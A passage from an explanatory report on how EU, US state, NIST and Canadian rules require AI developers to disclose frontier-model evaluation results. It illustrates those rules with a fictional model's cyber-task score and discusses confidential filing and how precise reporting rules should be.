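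The Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. News reports often gave only the figure of 30 companies, which makes the inquiry into evaluations look larger than the evidence shows. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety questions, so the public doesn't know how many there were.

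A request doesn't mean that the company broke the law. According to Arab 48, the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. If a reply is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. A company also risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, so it has a reason to keep its run records in order before a request arrives.

Outsiders can prompt an investigation too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model. Such a company could use that channel if it never received the documentation that Article 53 requires.

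### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of those risks, gives the results, and states how far outside evaluators were involved. They send summaries of risks from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. The Attorney General enforces the law.

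SB 53's duty to publish results covers assessments of catastrophic risk, so it doesn't apply to most of the benchmarks in a launch post. A developer could comply with the law without explaining how it got its GPQA Diamond score.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar, apart from Illinois' audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard because developers offer the same models in all three states.

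The main new requirement is the audit in Illinois. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that developers must report significant safety incidents and provide confidential channels for employees' concerns.

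*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditor measures a company against its own standards. Suppose one company's framework promises "appropriate testing before release", and another's promises three runs per task with 10 million tokens each. If both companies run a single test with a small token budget, the first may pass its audit and the second will fail. The law could therefore encourage companies to promise less, unless customers, journalists or the state object to vague frameworks.

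Two other California proposals concern the people who check AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify developers, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Neither proposal included rules for how developers report scores. Before relying on either, it's worth checking whether it became law and in what form.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no fine. A buyer who wants its commitments to be binding would have to put them in a contract.

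### Official guidance and standards

The laws leave most technical questions to voluntary guidance. The US standards agency NIST released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. NIST took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

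The draft's reporting section has three practices: testers should analyse statistical uncertainty, share the details and data of the evaluation, and qualify their claims. They should also consider publishing item-level results alongside the totals. The draft treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* argues that this is too weak for agents. Using transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, the researchers found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the final scores would not have revealed.

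A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST tested the document's method on results from 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), is shorter and easier to use. ISED asks every evaluator to disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation.

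The Canadian note is part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. The network's joint best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), covers automated evaluations but not attempts to break a model's safeguards, the interpretation of results, or tests of agents. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2 and METR's protocol. A tester who follows only the network's document would therefore miss much of what determines an agent's score.

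Formal standards could eventually carry more legal weight. If the EU publishes a harmonised standard for the duties in Article 53, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the parts of those duties that the standard covers. But the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate for it is evidence about the company's procedures but doesn't show whether a particular benchmark score is right.

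### One evaluation under four sets of rules

Suppose the developer of the fictional Larch models has revenue of $2 billion and sells its new model, Larch 3, in Europe and the United States. Larch 3 is advanced enough to fall under all these laws. The developer tests it on 80 tasks that involve attacking simulated networks, and it completes 22 (27.5%). The table shows which details of this test each text mentions.

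| Detail | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | EU Code's model report | California's SB 53 | Canadian note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 27.5% | Yes | Yes | Results, possibly in words | Yes |
| Tasks and scoring rule | Only "testing process" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exact model version | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompts, tools and token budget | No | Yes, as part of elicitation | No | Yes, as settings |
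| Scores of human experts | No | Yes, where applicable | No | No |
| 95% interval of 18% to 37% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Treatment of crashed runs | No | Arguably, as part of scoring | No | Arguably, as part of the method |
| Transcripts | No | Five random samples | No | No |
| Involvement of outside testers | No | Yes, with their access and resources | Yes | Yes, if they ran the test |
| Who paid the outside testers | No | No | No | Yes, as a possible conflict of interest |
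| Reasons for releasing the model | No | Yes | No | No |

The first column reflects only the two articles, and Annex XI may require some of the details marked "No". The third column is also a reasonable first guess for New York and Illinois, because their rules are close to California's, but from 2028 an Illinois auditor could ask for more.

The Code covers the most, but the public may never see what the developer files under it. One document could meet the Canadian recommendations and most of the Code's requirements, since the same run record supplies nearly all the entries. The developer would then only need to shorten it for California.

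### Should the details stay confidential?

Some details in a model report, such as working exploits in Larch 3's transcripts, shouldn't be public. Confidential filing lets a regulator see material that a developer would otherwise black out. Under Article 53, the authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, and the Code includes a promise of the same protection for model reports.

Confidential filing leaves a small regulator as the only outside reader. Outside researchers found many of the faults in published scores, often because a developer had disclosed a detail that seemed minor, such as the question format in OpenAI's virology test of o3. Confidential filings can't get that scrutiny. Outsiders also have trouble judging the regulator's work. When journalists asked about this summer's security incidents, a Commission spokesman said only that the Commission was in close contact with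 OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

Giving different audiences different amounts of detail would avoid much of this conflict. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, who may need to know every vulnerability. For the Larch 3 test, the public could have the score, the interval, the model version, the token budget and the number of crashed runs, none of which would help an attacker much. The full prompts and transcripts could go only to the AI Office.

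California's approach to redactions would also help, because it at least lets readers see that something is missing. Developers may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### How precise should the rules be?

Terms such as "summary" leave developers much of the choice about how much detail to give. The developer of Larch 3 could write, "Our tests found that the model's cyber abilities remain below our threshold," or it could publish a page with the score, the setup and the interval. Both are summaries of the same assessment, but only the second lets readers form their own view. The EU's rules are vague in a similar way. Signatories must report all "relevant" results and give an "adequate" number of evaluators access, and the developer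 is the first to judge what is relevant and adequate.

Lawmakers have reason to use such wording, because specific tests and limits can become outdated. If a 2024 law had required every developer to report SWE-bench Verified scores, developers would still have to run a test that OpenAI has shown to be faulty. If the law had also set a token limit based on 2024 budgets, tests run under it would now underestimate what the leading models can do. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage developers to game them.

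The AI Act deals with this by referring to the "state of the art", which changes as practice does. The Commission can also amend Annex XI when the technology changes. But nobody knows exactly what the state of the art requires until a regulator or court decides, and a developer can argue that its own method was good enough.

It would be more practical for a law to specify which facts an evaluation report must disclose and leave the choice of test to codes and standards, which are easier to revise. Those facts could be the token budget, the model version, the number of runs and the treatment of failures. The best token budget, for example, will change every year, but readers will always need to know which budget was used. California could do this without a new regulator by defining "summary" as a document that contains those facts.
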